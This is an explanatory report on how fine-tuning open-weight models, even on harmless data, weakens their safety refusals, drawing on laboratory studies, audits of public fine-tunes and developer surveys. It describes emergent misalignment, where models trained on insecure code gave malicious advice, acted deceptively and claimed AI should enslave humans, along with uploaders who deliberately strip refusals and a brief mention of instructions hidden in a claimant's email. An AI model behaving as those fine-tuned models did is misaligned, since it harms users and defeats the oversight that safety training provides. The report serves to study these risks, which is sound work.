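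Fine-tuning Kimi-Audio on a quarter of one dataset, selected in this way, raised its rate of harmful compliance on the standard AdvBench list from 4.6% to 58.1%. Another selection method raised it to 87.1%, while a random quarter raised it only to 5.4%. Across the three models and three sample sizes, random selection raised the rate in eight of nine cases, by 1 to 28 points, and lowered it slightly in the other. The random runs better indicate what a well-meaning team would get, although a team's data could happen to resemble the selected data.

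General ability changed much less than harmful compliance, by amounts that are easy to miss in daily use. Roh and colleagues compare the 53-point rise with a 5.3-point loss on a reasoning test, but the two figures come from different fine-tunes of Kimi-Audio. The fine-tune that lost 5.3 points was trained on multiple-choice questions, and its harmful compliance rose by 61 points. On the same reasoning test, one of the other two models lost 4.0 points and the other gained 0.7.

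### Why harmless examples weaken refusals

Researchers have proposed several explanations, which don't exclude one another.

One explanation is that safety training mostly governs the first few words of an answer. A model writes one fragment at a time, and each fragment depends on the ones before it. After "I'm sorry, but", it almost always goes on to refuse, and after "Dear Mrs. Hall", it almost always goes on to write the letter. Safety training can therefore achieve most of its effect by changing the opening. Fine-tuning on the 2,000 claims letters weakens that effect because none of them opens with a refusal, and each one makes some other opening more likely.

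Djuhera and colleagues looked for this pattern by comparing their fine-tuned models with the raw model that had received no safety training. At each position in the answer, they measured the distance between the two models' predictions with the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D = Σ P(w) × log [P(w) / Q(w)]

P(w) is the probability one model gives to the next fragment w, Q(w) is the other model's probability for it, and the sum runs over all possible fragments. If the two models give every fragment the same probability, D is zero. Suppose the fine-tuned model opens with a refusal 98% of the time and the raw model 10% of the time. If we count only two outcomes, refusal or not, D is about 2.2. If the fine-tuned model later gives a word a probability of 60% and the raw model gives it 55%, D at that point is about 0.005, again counting only two outcomes.

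In the telecom models, the distance was large for the first few fragments and then fell quickly, so the remaining effect of safety training was concentrated at the start of the answer. This fits the explanation, but the measurement may slightly overstate that concentration. Even a raw model tends to continue a refusal once it has the first words, so later words could look alike whether or not safety training had affected them.

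Alssum and colleagues explain the loss as *catastrophic forgetting*, a long-known problem in which a neural network that learns a new task gets worse at an old one, in this case refusing harmful requests. Fine-tuning rewards only the new answers, so nothing stops it from changing weights that the refusals depended on. Their best evidence comes from using stored safety examples during fine-tuning. With 250 of these examples in the math run, one method cut harmful compliance from 66.0% to 0.5%, while the share of math problems solved fell from 24.8% to 22.0%.

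The models may not have forgotten how to refuse, however. Roh and colleagues took a badly affected version of each of the three audio models and placed a written instruction to refuse harmful requests before the conversation. Harmful compliance on AdvBench fell below 1% in all three, which couldn't happen if the models had lost the ability to refuse. They also measured a signal inside two of the models that normally rises when a model is about to refuse. In one of them, it fell from about 186 to about 8 after audio training. They conclude that the models still recognize harmful requests but no longer act on that recognition.

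The measurement is weaker for Qwen2.5-Omni because that model originally complied with only one request, leaving a single example to define what compliance looks like inside it. But *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration in LLMs Fine-Tuning* uses a different method and reaches a similar conclusion, that fine-tuning shifts safety behavior to less influential parts of the weights without erasing it.

It is also possible to follow the weights while training is under way. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, identified a direction of change, v, that makes a model less safe, and checked it by moving the weights that way and watching safety fall. Then they fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 5,000 examples from Dolly, and at each step t calculated how far the weights had moved along v from their starting point θ₀:

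p(t) = (θₜ − θ₀) · v

This number rose throughout training, although the data were ordinary. Movement in a corresponding safe direction stayed near zero. *Secure LLM Fine-Tuning via Safety-Aware Probing* (2025) suggests this happens because the changes that improve a model at its task partly overlap with those that make it more harmful.

Most of the loss of safety came late in the run, when the weights were moving more slowly. Early on, p(t), the measure of weight movement, rose from 0 to 6 while an automatic safety score fell only from about 5 to 4. The score later dropped below 1. Researchers call the region in which a model can absorb changes and stay safe a "safety basin". If its edge is this steep, two modestly different training runs could end with very different rates of harmful compliance. A team that tested its model early and then kept training might also be falsely reassured.

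The most recent explanation, from *Safety Offset Learning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, October 2026), is that a model trained to answer harmless requests it used to refuse may also start answering harmful ones. The paper uses its title as the name for this effect. Models sometimes refuse harmless requests because they sound dangerous. For example, an insurer's model might refuse to write a letter about how a suspicious fire started. If the training data contain a proper answer to that request, the model learns to answer it.

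One experiment compared four sets of 100 harmless examples, with the same answers in each set. Before fine-tuning, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct refused 6%, 18%, 49% and 88% of the requests in the four sets. After fine-tuning, its average harmfulness on AdvBench, on a scale from 1 to 5, was 1.07, 1.62, 1.72 and 2.03 respectively. The more refusals the fine-tuning had to overturn, the more harmful the model became. In other experiments, the effect was much smaller when the model could fit the data by learning a narrow rule instead of changing its general readiness to refuse.

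The team's attempt to confirm this explanation was inconclusive. They trained the models on the same kind of requests with refusals as the answers, which should have left safety intact. It did, but only because the models became so prone to refusing that they also turned down between two thirds and all of a set of ordinary requests. The finding is still a problem for providers that scan training data before a hosted job, because an automatic check for harmful content flagged none of the examples in the study's main dataset, yet training on it weakened the safety of all three models.

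### How much harm does ordinary data do?

The same study found that fine-tuning did much less harm when the data wasn't designed to cause it. Wang, Hu and colleagues trained three recent models on 1,000 examples from a cleaned version of Alpaca. Average harmfulness on AdvBench afterwards was between 1.00 and 1.13 out of 5. The 3% figure for math problems also comes from their experiments. They say fine-tuning on ordinary safe data preserves a model's refusals, which is nearly the opposite of what Qi and colleagues found with the original Alpaca in 2023.

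An average near 1 can include some bad answers. AdvBench has 520 requests, so the average would be 1.13 if 17 answers scored 5 and the rest scored 1. On two other lists, the models trained on cleaned Alpaca averaged between 1.08 and 1.69. The top of that range is close to the 1.79 that Llama-2 scored in 2023 on the same scale, although the requests and the judge were different. The study gives no scores on those two lists from before the training, so the 1.69 may or may not reflect a loss of safety.

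In *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025) had already argued that the danger of ordinary data was exaggerated, and blamed poor training settings. After they trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on Dolly, harmful compliance was 16.0%, much like the 2023 result. They then varied the learning rate, the batch size, the number of passes through the data and the number of batches combined before each update. The best combination lowered harmful compliance to 4.6% with no loss of quality on a test of following instructions.

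The two sides overlap, since four of the people who wrote that paper also co-wrote *Unforgotten Safety*, which reported the 66% figure. The table lists one result from each of the text-model studies.

| Study | Starting model | Harmless data | Learning rate; batch size | How it counted | Harmful compliance after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qi and colleagues | Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 0.00002; 128 | GPT-4 as judge | 16.1% |
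| Kim and colleagues | Llama-2-7B-Chat | Dolly | Ordinary, then tuned | Refusal phrases | 16.0%, then 4.6% |
| Alssum and colleagues | Llama-2-7B with the team's own safety training | 5,000 math problems | 0.00005; 5 | Llama Guard as judge | 66.0% |
| Djuhera and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 64 telecom questions | 0.0001; 32 | Llama Guard as judge | 17.5% |
| Wang, Hu and colleagues | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 1,000 math problems | 0.0001; 4 | Refusal phrases | 3% |

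The choice of test accounts for some of the spread in results. Wang, Hu and colleagues counted an answer as harmful if it contained no refusal phrase such as "I cannot". By that measure, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered 1% of AdvBench requests before fine-tuning. Djuhera and colleagues, who used another AI model as the judge, measured rates of 7.9% and 11.3% for the same model without fine-tuning on two general lists. AdvBench seems to be an easy test for recent models, so studies that rely on it will probably find less damage.

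Counting refusal phrases can also exaggerate how harmful a model has become. The October study's team designed its main dataset to weaken refusals. After training on it, one model gave no refusal phrase in 94% of cases, but its average harmfulness was only 2.47 out of 5.

The starting model also matters and may explain much of the contrast between 66% and 3%. Alssum and colleagues trained their model on 10,000 safety examples, while the 3% model had been through Meta's own safety training, which was presumably far more thorough and may be harder to undo. This difference can't be the whole explanation, because Qwen2.5-3B, a finished chat model, reached 63.5% in Kim and colleagues' experiments after training on Dolly with ordinary settings.

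The choice of training data matters even when everything else stays the same, as the math and movie-review models show. Kim and colleagues also found that Llama-2 answered 18.5% of harmful requests after training on Alpaca, but none after training on 15,000 examples from ORCA, another public collection of instructions. They couldn't fully explain the difference. ORCA resembled a set of safety examples a little more closely than Alpaca did, but the similarity was very low for both.

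Kim and colleagues make a good case that the learning rate matters, and their explanation fits the idea of a safety basin. When they added random noise to a model's weights, refusals disappeared while the model's usefulness declined only slowly. Large, erratic steps are thus more likely to damage refusals than skills. But the learning rate can't explain the difference between the two math results, because the study that found 3% used the higher rate. The length of training might explain it, since the 66% model went through about 3,000 updates and the runs in the October study lasted at most 1,000.

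Kim and colleagues probably go too far when they say that good settings can largely avoid the problem. Phi-3, a small model from Microsoft, still answered 18.3% of harmful requests under their best settings, down from 49.0%. On prompts written to trick a model into complying, the tuned Llama-2 complied 48.9% of the time, compared with 57.5% under ordinary settings, and it helped with harmless prompts somewhat less often. *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models* (2025) also finds, on theoretical grounds, a trade-off between safety and capability, whose severity depends partly on how much the safety data and the task data overlap.

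Kim and colleagues found their best settings by trying many combinations and measuring harmful compliance for each, a search they call costly. A claims team that tunes its settings at all will tune them to produce good letters rather than to reduce harmful compliance. Adapters may help somewhat, as they change the weights less than full fine-tuning does. In the Llama-2 experiment on Dolly, harmful compliance was 3.7% after fine-tuning with LoRA and 16.0% after full fine-tuning. But an adapter doesn't guarantee safety, since Alssum and colleagues and Roh and colleagues also used LoRA.

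### Emergent misalignment

The experiments so far count answers to harmful requests, but training can also change a model in ways that such a count would miss. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained models to write insecure computer code without telling the user. The models then gave malicious advice, acted deceptively and asserted that AI should enslave humans, in conversations that had nothing to do with code. The team named this *emergent misalignment*.

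Betley, Warncke and colleagues published a fuller account, *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, in *Nature* in January 2026. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which every answer contained a security flaw. The resulting model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on new tasks. It also gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on a selected set of questions unrelated to coding, while the original GPT-4o gave none. The rate was about 50% with GPT-4.1, a more capable model, and weaker models hardly showed the effect.

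The control experiments help narrow down the cause. Training on secure code did not produce the effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had explicitly asked for it, for example to teach a class about security. The researchers suspect that the difference lies in the intent the answers seem to express. A model may learn to act like someone who wishes people harm when it is trained to slip flaws into a stranger's program, but not when it is trained to give a teacher examples.

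Another control compared the insecure-code models with models trained to comply with harmful requests. The models trained to comply did so but did not become broadly misaligned. The insecure-code models typically still refused explicit harmful requests but gave hostile advice in answer to innocent questions. A company that tested such a model only with harmful requests could therefore miss the misalignment.

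Further experiments in the *Nature* paper also produced the effect by training models on number sequences with sinister associations, and it was stronger when the test questions had the same format as the training data. Raw models that had never received safety training developed it too, so developers' safety-training methods can't be its only cause. The team also tracked a 32-billion-weight coding model during training. After about 40 updates, the version trained on insecure code began to show more misalignment than one trained on secure code. The two versions already wrote different code by then, but their coding kept changing as the misalignment developed, so the researchers doubt that simply stopping training early would help.

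Other groups have since used data closer to ordinary business. Betley and colleagues review experiments with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless advice about extreme sports, in which up to 40% of answers were misaligned. Synthetic data on legal matters, careers and car maintenance produced similar results. One group also used incorrect answers written by people. These caused broad misalignment too, but the misalignment was closely correlated with incoherence, so the models' answers may reflect confusion as much as hostility. That experiment is probably the closest to training on a company's archive, where the mistakes were also made by people.

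Researchers are still uncertain why training a model on a narrow flaw can make it broadly misaligned. Roh and colleagues cite a study that traced the effect to internal features representing a misaligned "persona" and found that harmless fine-tuning could suppress them. Intelligibberish's blog post *Why Teaching AI One Bad Trick Makes It Broadly Evil* (2026) summarizes another follow-up study, which found that becoming generally misaligned fitted the training data better than learning the narrow flaw alone. If that holds up, a model would become broadly misaligned because that is easier than learning only the narrow flaw.

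For the claims team, the risk depends on what the letters say. Two thousand honest letters with a few errors don't resemble 6,000 tasks in which every answer is flawed. An archive in which staff had routinely talked customers out of valid claims would be closer to those tasks, and the team might not see anything wrong with it. Nobody appears to have tested such data.

### From the laboratory to a company's model

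The models in these experiments are small by today's standards, but so are the ones that employees can run on a workstation. The experiments therefore match fairly closely what a team does when it fine-tunes an open-weight model with eight billion parameters. There is less evidence about the much larger models that a company might train on rented processors. The results for GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o show that size alone doesn't protect a model. Emergent misalignment was worse in the more capable models, so experiments on small models may understate that risk.

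A company can't predict from these results how much of its own model's safety training will be lost. Published rates of harmful answers from finished chat models fine-tuned on ordinary data range from zero to more than 60%, and a dataset's description is a poor guide to where a model will fall in that range. Someone has to test the fine-tuned model itself, preferably more than once, because results can vary between test runs. Methods for repairing the damage exist, but someone has to know that the model needs them. A team working without approval is unlikely to test or repair its model, and the usual signs of quality don't reveal the damage, as the telecom models show.

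Researchers' tests also don't match what could go wrong at an insurer. Lists such as AdvBench contain requests for help with hacking, violence and fraud, most of which the claims team's staff will never make. Their model is more likely to fail by sending one customer's medical history to another, or by obeying an instruction that a dishonest claimant has hidden in an email. The rise on the telecom requests suggests that refusals also weaken in a model's own field, but those requests were still openly harmful. None of these experiments measured whether fine-tuning makes a model more likely to disclose a file to the wrong person.

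## What public model repositories reveal about modified models

Researchers made the fine-tuned models in those experiments to study them. Hugging Face has hundreds of thousands of derivative models that people made for their own purposes, so it gives a better idea of what happens to models outside the laboratory. But it shows only the public part of a mostly private practice. The insurer's claims team, for example, has no reason to upload its adapter. WYSU (2026), a US public radio station, reported that it is difficult to get a full picture of how people use open-weight models on their own computers.

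### Family trees

*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) is the largest map of these derivatives, covering the 1.86 million models that were on Hugging Face in 2025. Uploaders can tag a model with the name of its parent and whether it is a fine-tune, an adapter, a merge or a *quantization* (a compressed copy that stores each weight with fewer bits). The paper uses these tags to link models into family trees. IBM's Granite 3.1, for example, had 146 descendants over five generations. Eighteen of them, five fine-tunes and thirteen quantizations, came directly from IBM's model. Only two of the eighteen, both fine-tunes, had children of their own.

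Some family trees of models run to nearly 40 generations, but most lines of descent are much shorter. Laufer and colleagues counted 191,072 links from a parent model to a fine-tune. In 40,922 of them the parent was itself a fine-tune, so about one fine-tune in five had been through at least two rounds of fine-tuning. They didn't test how the models behave, and it isn't known whether refusals weaken further with each generation.

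The accuracy of the trees depends on the tags that uploaders provide. If someone merges an adapter into a model and uploads the result without naming the parent, it looks like a new model. Laufer and colleagues acknowledge that they miss every relationship that nobody logged, so the real trees are probably larger and deeper. An organization tracing the lineage of a downloaded model often has to rely on the same tags, unless it can test the weights.

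Documentation also tends to get shorter from parent to child. About 67% of the models had a *model card*, the page that describes a model's uses, performance and risks, and the median card had 238 words. Models with known relatives nearly always had one, but a parent's card was on average about twice as long as its child's. About 30% of derivatives had cards containing the words "automatically generated" or "generated automatically", which Laufer and colleagues attribute to the software people use to make fine-tunes and adapters. A short card can be adequate if it refers readers to the parent's card for the basics, but referring them there for safety results is not adequate.

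Licenses change too, mostly from restrictive to permissive. They differed in 15% of 320,065 parent-child pairs, or about 48,000 cases. Google's license for its Gemma models, for example, forbids certain uses and requires anyone who passes on a derivative to include the agreement. Gemma derivatives with a different license most often used Apache 2.0 or MIT, which have no such conditions. Laufer and colleagues point out that this may violate the parent's terms. A company that reads only the license on the derivative's page could overlook restrictions that still apply.

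### What people download

Upload counts give a famous model the same weight as one that only its maker ever opened. In *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) instead measured use with Hugging Face's internal download records from June 2020 to August 2025, counting at most one download per user per day. They excluded models with fewer than 200 total downloads, which removed more than half of the 1.88 million models but only 2.4% of the downloads. The remaining 851,000 models had 2.2 billion downloads.

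Downloads are a rough measure of use. Some old models have enormous totals because automated software keeps downloading them without doing much with them. Longpre and colleagues therefore counted only downloads within a year of a model's creation for several of their results.

Public model repositories have a growing layer of intermediaries who compress, fine-tune and repackage other people's models. Among models created in the year to August 2025, lmstudio-community, an online community, had the largest share of downloads, at 16.4%. DeepSeek, a major Chinese developer, had 9.6%. An employee who reports using a well-known model may therefore have a copy that came through a third party. Most repackaging is presumably harmless, but a model inventory that records only the well-known name would omit whoever last changed the file.

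The share of downloads going to models whose makers disclosed available training data also fell, from 79.3% in 2022 to 39% in 2025. These figures cover all kinds of models, including image generators and original releases, so they don't measure disclosure by fine-tuners in particular. But they suggest that a reviewer will often be unable to inspect the training data, even though laboratory results differ greatly between harmless datasets.

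In March, Hugging Face (2026) reported that it had more than 2 million public models, about half of which had fewer than 200 downloads. The Qwen family from the Chinese company Alibaba had more than 113,000 derivatives, or over 200,000 counting every model with a Qwen tag. The study by Longpre and colleagues found that 2,875 models, made up of the top 200 from each week since June 2020, account for 49.6% of all downloads. Hugging Face mistakenly attributes that percentage to the 200 most downloaded models, so downloads are less concentrated than its post suggests, though still very concentrated.

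More than 30% of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue, have verified accounts on Hugging Face. Of the repository figures, this comes closest to measuring corporate use, but an account doesn't show whether staff fine-tune models or who approves the work. A team with a workstation can also download most open-weight models without using the company's account.

Studies of model downloads leave out the models with few downloads. These may be the closest public equivalent to an office adapter, since somebody made each one for a particular purpose and hardly anyone else wanted it.

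### An audit of public fine-tunes

None of these counts involved testing a model. *Safety Direction Adapter* (Han and Takahashi, 2026), from Japan's National Institute of Information and Communications Technology (NICT), tested public fine-tunes in their existing form before trying a repair method.

An initial census on January 7, 2026, of four popular families of small models, with one to two billion weights each, found 2,688 fine-tunes and adapters. A search of their model cards for words related to fine-tuning and safety narrowed these to 1,298. A language model then answered four yes-or-no questions about each remaining card. It classified 1,067 cards as documenting the task, 1,060 the training method, 362 the dataset, and 147 any safety-related intent or measures. Only 65 cards documented all four.

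The 147 cards are about 5% of the census. Even that share makes the uploaders look better than it should, because a card also counted if it announced that the maker had removed the model's refusals.

Han and Takahashi hand-picked well-documented models from this list to get a mix of tasks and methods, with and without safety notes, and deliberately included some unsafe ones. The main audit compared eight Llama models and four Qwen models with the safety-trained original of each family. They later added four derivatives of each of two larger models, which have 8 billion and 27 billion weights.

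The audit used 15 public tests, grouped into four measures. *Safety* covers refusing harmful requests, and *Cyber* covers refusing to help with cyberattacks. *Excess* covers answering harmless requests that a nervous model might refuse, while *General* covers knowledge and reasoning. Every score runs from 0 to 100, and higher is better. On each safety test, for instance, the score is

S = 100 × (1 − harmful compliance rate)

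and the Safety measure is the average over five such tests. The loss from modification is the original's score minus the derivative's, so a negative loss means that the derivative did better.

| Family | Derivatives | Safety loss | Cyber loss | Excess loss | General loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 8 | 4.9 | 4.8 | −2.6 | 9.5 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 4 | −0.7 | 2.3 | 20.1 | 9.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4 | −1.4 | 8.4 | 3.8 | 13.4 |
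| Qwen3.5-27B | 4 | 2.3 | −0.1 | 3.5 | 8.5 |

On average, the derivatives lost more general ability than safety in all four families. This is nearly the reverse of the laboratory results, in which models often kept their general ability while their refusals dropped sharply. The General scores of the smallest models are weak evidence, because the original Llama scored only 16.9 out of 100 and could not fall much further, but the larger models show the same pattern. Users of a specialized model might not notice such a loss, since they would rarely ask it anything outside its specialty.

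The small Qwen models mostly got worse in a different way, by refusing far more harmless requests. One of them, trained to call software functions, gained 18.5 points on Safety but lost 29.7 on Excess. Much of its apparent safety gain may come from refusing more requests of every kind.

### What the Llama average hides

The eight small Llama models lost an average of 4.9 points on Safety, but this average is easy to misread because the models have little in common.

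| Model | Safety loss | Distance from the original's weights |
|---|---|---|
| Raw Llama-3.2-1B, before Meta's safety training | 17.47 | 18.3% |
| Chat model trained on a content-safety dataset | 14.16 | 18.3% |
| Function-calling model, second version | 5.65 | 1.3% |
| Coding model | 3.05 | 18.3% |
| Cyber threat assessment model | 1.98 | 3.8% |
| Model with refusals deliberately removed | 1.92 | 3.4% |
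| Function-calling model, first version | 1.09 | 0.9% |
| Step-by-step instruction model | −6.19 | 2.4% |

The losses add up to 39.13, and 39.13 / 8 = 4.9. But the first model isn't a fine-tune of the safety-trained original at all. It is the raw model from which Meta made that original, and Han and Takahashi included it partly to see whether their repair would work on it. Without it, the mean is

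(39.13 − 17.47) / 7 = 21.66 / 7 = 3.1.

Almost two thirds of what remains comes from the chat model. Leaving that out as well gives

(21.66 − 14.16) / 6 = 7.50 / 6 = 1.25,

or about a quarter of the published average. The median of the seven fine-tunes, which no single extreme case can move very far, is 1.98 points.

A typical loss in this group is therefore about 2 points and the worst is about 14, while one model became 6 points safer. That model also improved by nearly 12 points on Cyber, although its card has no safety note. The average describes none of these models well, and an organization with a single fine-tuned model could see a change anywhere in this range or outside it.

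The last column of the table may explain the worst case. It shows how far the weights in one middle layer lie from those of the safety-trained original. The distance is exactly the same, 18.3%, for the raw model, the chat model and the coding model, and below 4% for the other five. The makers of the chat and coding models most likely started from the raw model, so there was no safety training to damage. If so, only five of the eight are fine-tunes of the safety-trained model, and their mean loss is 0.9 points.

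An office team could easily make the same mistake, because the two versions are called Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, and the one with the shorter name was never taught to refuse. A reassuring description also guarantees little, as the chat model shows, since its maker had trained it on a dataset about content safety. Han and Takahashi conclude that safety notes on model cards are a poor guide to how a model will perform.

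There are good reasons to discount differences of one or two points. Three AI judges decided by majority vote whether each answer was a refusal, and they agreed unanimously on only 22.4% of about 276,000 answers. Han and Takahashi treat the size of the differences as only a rough indication. It is also odd that the model whose maker had deliberately removed its refusals lost less than 2 points. Either the removal hardly worked, or these tests are bad at detecting it in such a small model. The safety-trained original scored only 55.8 on Safety, so it already complied with about 44% of the requests on an average test.

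The audit may also have understated the damage because every model received the same written instructions to refuse unsafe requests. Such instructions largely restored refusals in the audio experiments by Roh and colleagues, so a team that runs its model without them could see more damage than the audit found.

### Deliberately unrestricted models

Some uploaders deliberately remove a model's refusals and advertise this. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) searched Hugging Face for words that usually mark such models and found 8,608 repositories from 1,303 accounts by September 9, 2025, about 0.4% of the more than 2 million models on the site. Together they had at least 43.1 million downloads, compared with 38.4 million for one popular ordinary model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Twenty accounts were responsible for almost 86% of the repositories' downloads.

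The labels are broadly accurate. Sokhansanj put 50 unsafe requests to 20 of the modified models and to five unmodified ones. On average, the modified models complied at least partly with 80.0% of the requests, compared with 19.2% for the unmodified models.

A later study, 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), found 3,471 original unrestricted models published between January 2024 and early March 2026. Including compressed copies, merges and some datasets, it found 12,360 repositories, well under 1% of the site. The slowdown Sokhansanj noticed in the summer of 2025 doesn't seem to have lasted, since uploads reached 879 to 1,077 a month in early 2026.

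The two totals can't be compared directly. Sokhansanj's search terms included "roleplay", which may have brought in models made for fiction, while 10a Labs used an AI classifier to throw out false matches. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), a study of criminal uses, calls finding these models on a large scale the biggest barrier to studying them.

Compressed copies make up about two thirds of the 10a Labs total, an average of 2.4 for each original. They stay available when somebody takes the original down, so a company that blocks one download page has not blocked the model. 10a Labs also found 1,643 public software projects that use or recommend an unrestricted model, and classified a quarter of them as explicitly malicious. The purpose of the rest was ambiguous. Document processing, which an office could easily have a use for, accounted for 16% of the projects. The count doesn't show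 who runs the software or where.

These figures are of very little use for estimating accidental damage. Both searches depended largely on names, tags and descriptions, and a team that weakens its model's refusals without noticing will not mention it there. The share of public models with weak refusals could be much higher than the share that advertise them.

### Servers open to the internet

Internet scans give a partial view of models in use rather than in storage. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, a joint investigation with the internet-scanning company Censys, looked for publicly reachable computers running Ollama, a popular program for using open-weight models on one's own hardware. It found 175,108 different machines in 130 countries over 293 days, according to TechInformed. The Hacker News (2026) reported that a little over 30% were in China and that nearly half of all the machines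 had models set up to call other software tools.

Ollama by default accepts requests only from the computer it runs on, so the scan found machines where someone had changed this setting. It would miss a model on the claims team's workstation unless a colleague had changed the setting and the company's firewall let outside traffic through. But the total includes home computers and counts every machine seen during the 293 days, so fewer were reachable on any one day.

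The scan is good evidence that many people run models that no provider can monitor. It can't show how many of the machines belong to companies or whether anybody approved them, and the published totals don't separate fine-tuned models from original ones. The finding about tools matters most to an insurer, because a model that can call other software may be able to open files or send messages.

### How private adapters may differ

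Models that companies modify privately could be safer than the public ones. Public repositories attract hobbyists and people who want to remove refusals, and Han and Takahashi deliberately included some of the resulting models in their audit. A company's engineers are more likely to start from a safety-trained model and to train it on ordinary, benign documents. Some will have a colleague who insists on testing the result.

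There are equally plausible reasons to expect private models to be worse. Han and Takahashi sampled models whose makers had described their work, and they say the sample's averages aren't estimates for public models in general. Someone who makes an internal adapter may not describe it at all and won't get complaints from outside users. Company data is also narrower and more repetitive than many public datasets, and in some experiments training on narrow data did more damage than training on general instructions.

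Differences in size and access further complicate the comparison. Most of the audited models are smaller than what a good workstation can run, and the eight larger ones are too few to show a trend. None of the models had access to a customer database and an email account during the audit.

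## Surveys and interviews on open-weight models and unapproved AI use

Many software developers have what they need to fine-tune a model, and many employees use AI in ways their employer hasn't approved. But no published survey appears to measure how often people fine-tune models without approval. The existing surveys and interviews are still useful because they cover people inside organizations, including those who would never upload an adapter to a public repository. They can rule out some guesses, as long as readers consider whom the researchers asked and about what.

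### Who is in a position to fine-tune

In May 2026, Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, and the research firm SlashData surveyed 1,494 developers who were adding AI functions to their applications. SlashData's *Open models lead developer adoption at 79%* reports that 79% used open models and 71% used closed ones. Half used both, 29% used only open models and 21% used only closed ones. (Surveys often call open-weight models "open" or "open source".)

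Of the developers who used open models, 51% ran them in production, which means in a working product or service rather than a trial. The share of all surveyed developers with an open model in production is therefore

0.79 × 0.51 = 0.40,

or about 600 people. The multiplication works because the 51% is a share of the same people who make up the 79%.

The 79% is probably a better guide than the 40% to how many of these developers could fine-tune a model, because fine-tuning doesn't require a production system. An engineer who only tries out open models on a good workstation has everything necessary. Neither figure measures that share exactly, since some of the 600 probably use an open model that another company hosts for them and have never handled the weights. The 79% also doesn't carry over well to offices in general, because the survey left out everyone who wasn't building AI into software.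 The insurer's claims team would have been left out unless one of its members was a developer.

Among professional developers who used open models, the share with one in production was between 53% and 57% regardless of company size. For closed models, the share rose from 54% at small businesses to 73% at companies with more than 1,000 employees. SlashData concludes that large companies can't overcome the obstacles to using open models just by spending more. Developers mostly described these obstacles as deployment, scaling, maintenance and infrastructure costs. A team that wants one model for its own use avoids most of them, because it has nothing to scale and often doesn't plan to maintain the model. The obstacles to putting open models in official products may therefore do little to stop employees from running them on workstations.

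Mozilla's announcement gives the sample as more than 950 developers, which probably refers to the 954 professional developers in the breakdown by company size.

In an earlier survey, McKinsey, the Mozilla Foundation and the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation asked more than 700 technology leaders and senior developers in 41 countries about their organizations. McKinsey's *Open source technology in the age of AI* reports that 63% said their organization used an open source AI model, including 72% of those in the technology industry. McKinsey's summary gives no figure for how many of these organizations modify the models. It mentions that some have outside firms evaluate the models they use, which is a sensible precaution but covers only the version the outside firm received.

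### Who already fine-tunes

The investment firm Amplify Partners and the software companies Notion and Vercel asked about fine-tuning itself in a survey of 1,053 people who build with AI, conducted between May 16 and June 15, 2026. Notion's *We surveyed over 1,000 engineers building with AI* reports that 17% used open-weight models that their own team had fine-tuned. When asked how they adapt a model's behavior, 26% included fine-tuning and 80% included adjusting its instructions. The 26% presumably includes people who fine-tune closed models through a provider.

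The partners published two different totals for open-weight models. Notion puts the share of respondents who use them at 54%, the sum of 37% who use them as released and 17% who use fine-tuned ones. Amplify Partners' *The 2026 AI Engineering Report* (2026) puts it at 45%. Respondents could choose both answers, so Notion seems to have counted some people twice. If 45% is right, the share who chose both is

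37% + 17% − 45% = 9%.

On that reading, 17 of every 45 respondents who use open-weight models, or 38%, have a version that their own team fine-tuned. Many people who have the weights seem to go on to change them.

These respondents aren't typical employees, however. According to *The 2026 State of AI Engineering* (Yaron, 2026), about 68% work at organizations with fewer than 100 people, and 23% are founders or chief technology officers. In a company of twenty, the founder who fine-tunes a model may also be the only person who could approve it. The published results don't show whether anyone else approved the fine-tuning.

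They do give an idea of how much testing such models receive. When asked how they evaluate AI outputs, 61% of respondents chose manual review or "vibe checks", which means reading some answers and forming an impression. Only 15% chose adversarial testing, and 15% said they closely monitor safety or policy violations in production. These are shares of all respondents, not only those who fine-tune. If the fine-tuners are similar, most of their models, approved or not, have probably never been tested on a list of harmful requests.

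In other surveys of AI builders, the share that fine-tunes models falls between a quarter and a little over two fifths. Yaron (2025), in *The 2025 AI Engineering Report*, found that 41% of several hundred engineers fine-tuned the models they used, many of them with LoRA. LangChain's *State of Agent Engineering*, from a company that sells tools for building AI agents, found that 57% of organizations did not fine-tune, which leaves at most 43% that did. DataTalks.Club's *AI Engineering & LLMs*, a survey of an online community of practitioners, found that 29% fine-tuned, and in the community's previous survey 73% did not.

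| Survey | When | Who answered | Share that fine-tunes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yaron | Published June 2025 | Hundreds of engineers | 41% |
| LangChain | November–December 2025 | 1,340 people, 63% in technology | At most 43% of organizations |
| DataTalks.Club | 2025–2026 | Members of a practitioners' community | 29% |
| Notion | May–June 2026 | 1,053 people, mostly at small companies | 26%; 17% for open-weight models |

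The DataTalks.Club figure deserves little weight. The community's page gives no sample size, but all its percentages for application patterns and use cases are consistent with as few as 34 respondents. If there were 34, the 29% figure would represent ten people.

Amplify's figures show an apparent fall from 41% to 26% in a year, but the two surveys had different respondents, and the later one asked a narrower question, about adapting models "for your product". Some decline is plausible, since newer models often do well with instructions alone. Wang, Kahl and Xu (2026), in *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race*, report that large companies have moved away from fine-tuning, while startups frequently deploy fine-tuned open models. They work for Andreessen Horowitz, an investor in OpenAI, and surveyed 100 executives from the world's 2,000 largest companies. The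 firm acknowledges that the sample wasn't random and may over-represent companies that are ahead in AI. Also, a vice president can describe a company's fine-tuning strategy but may not know what the claims team has on its workstation.

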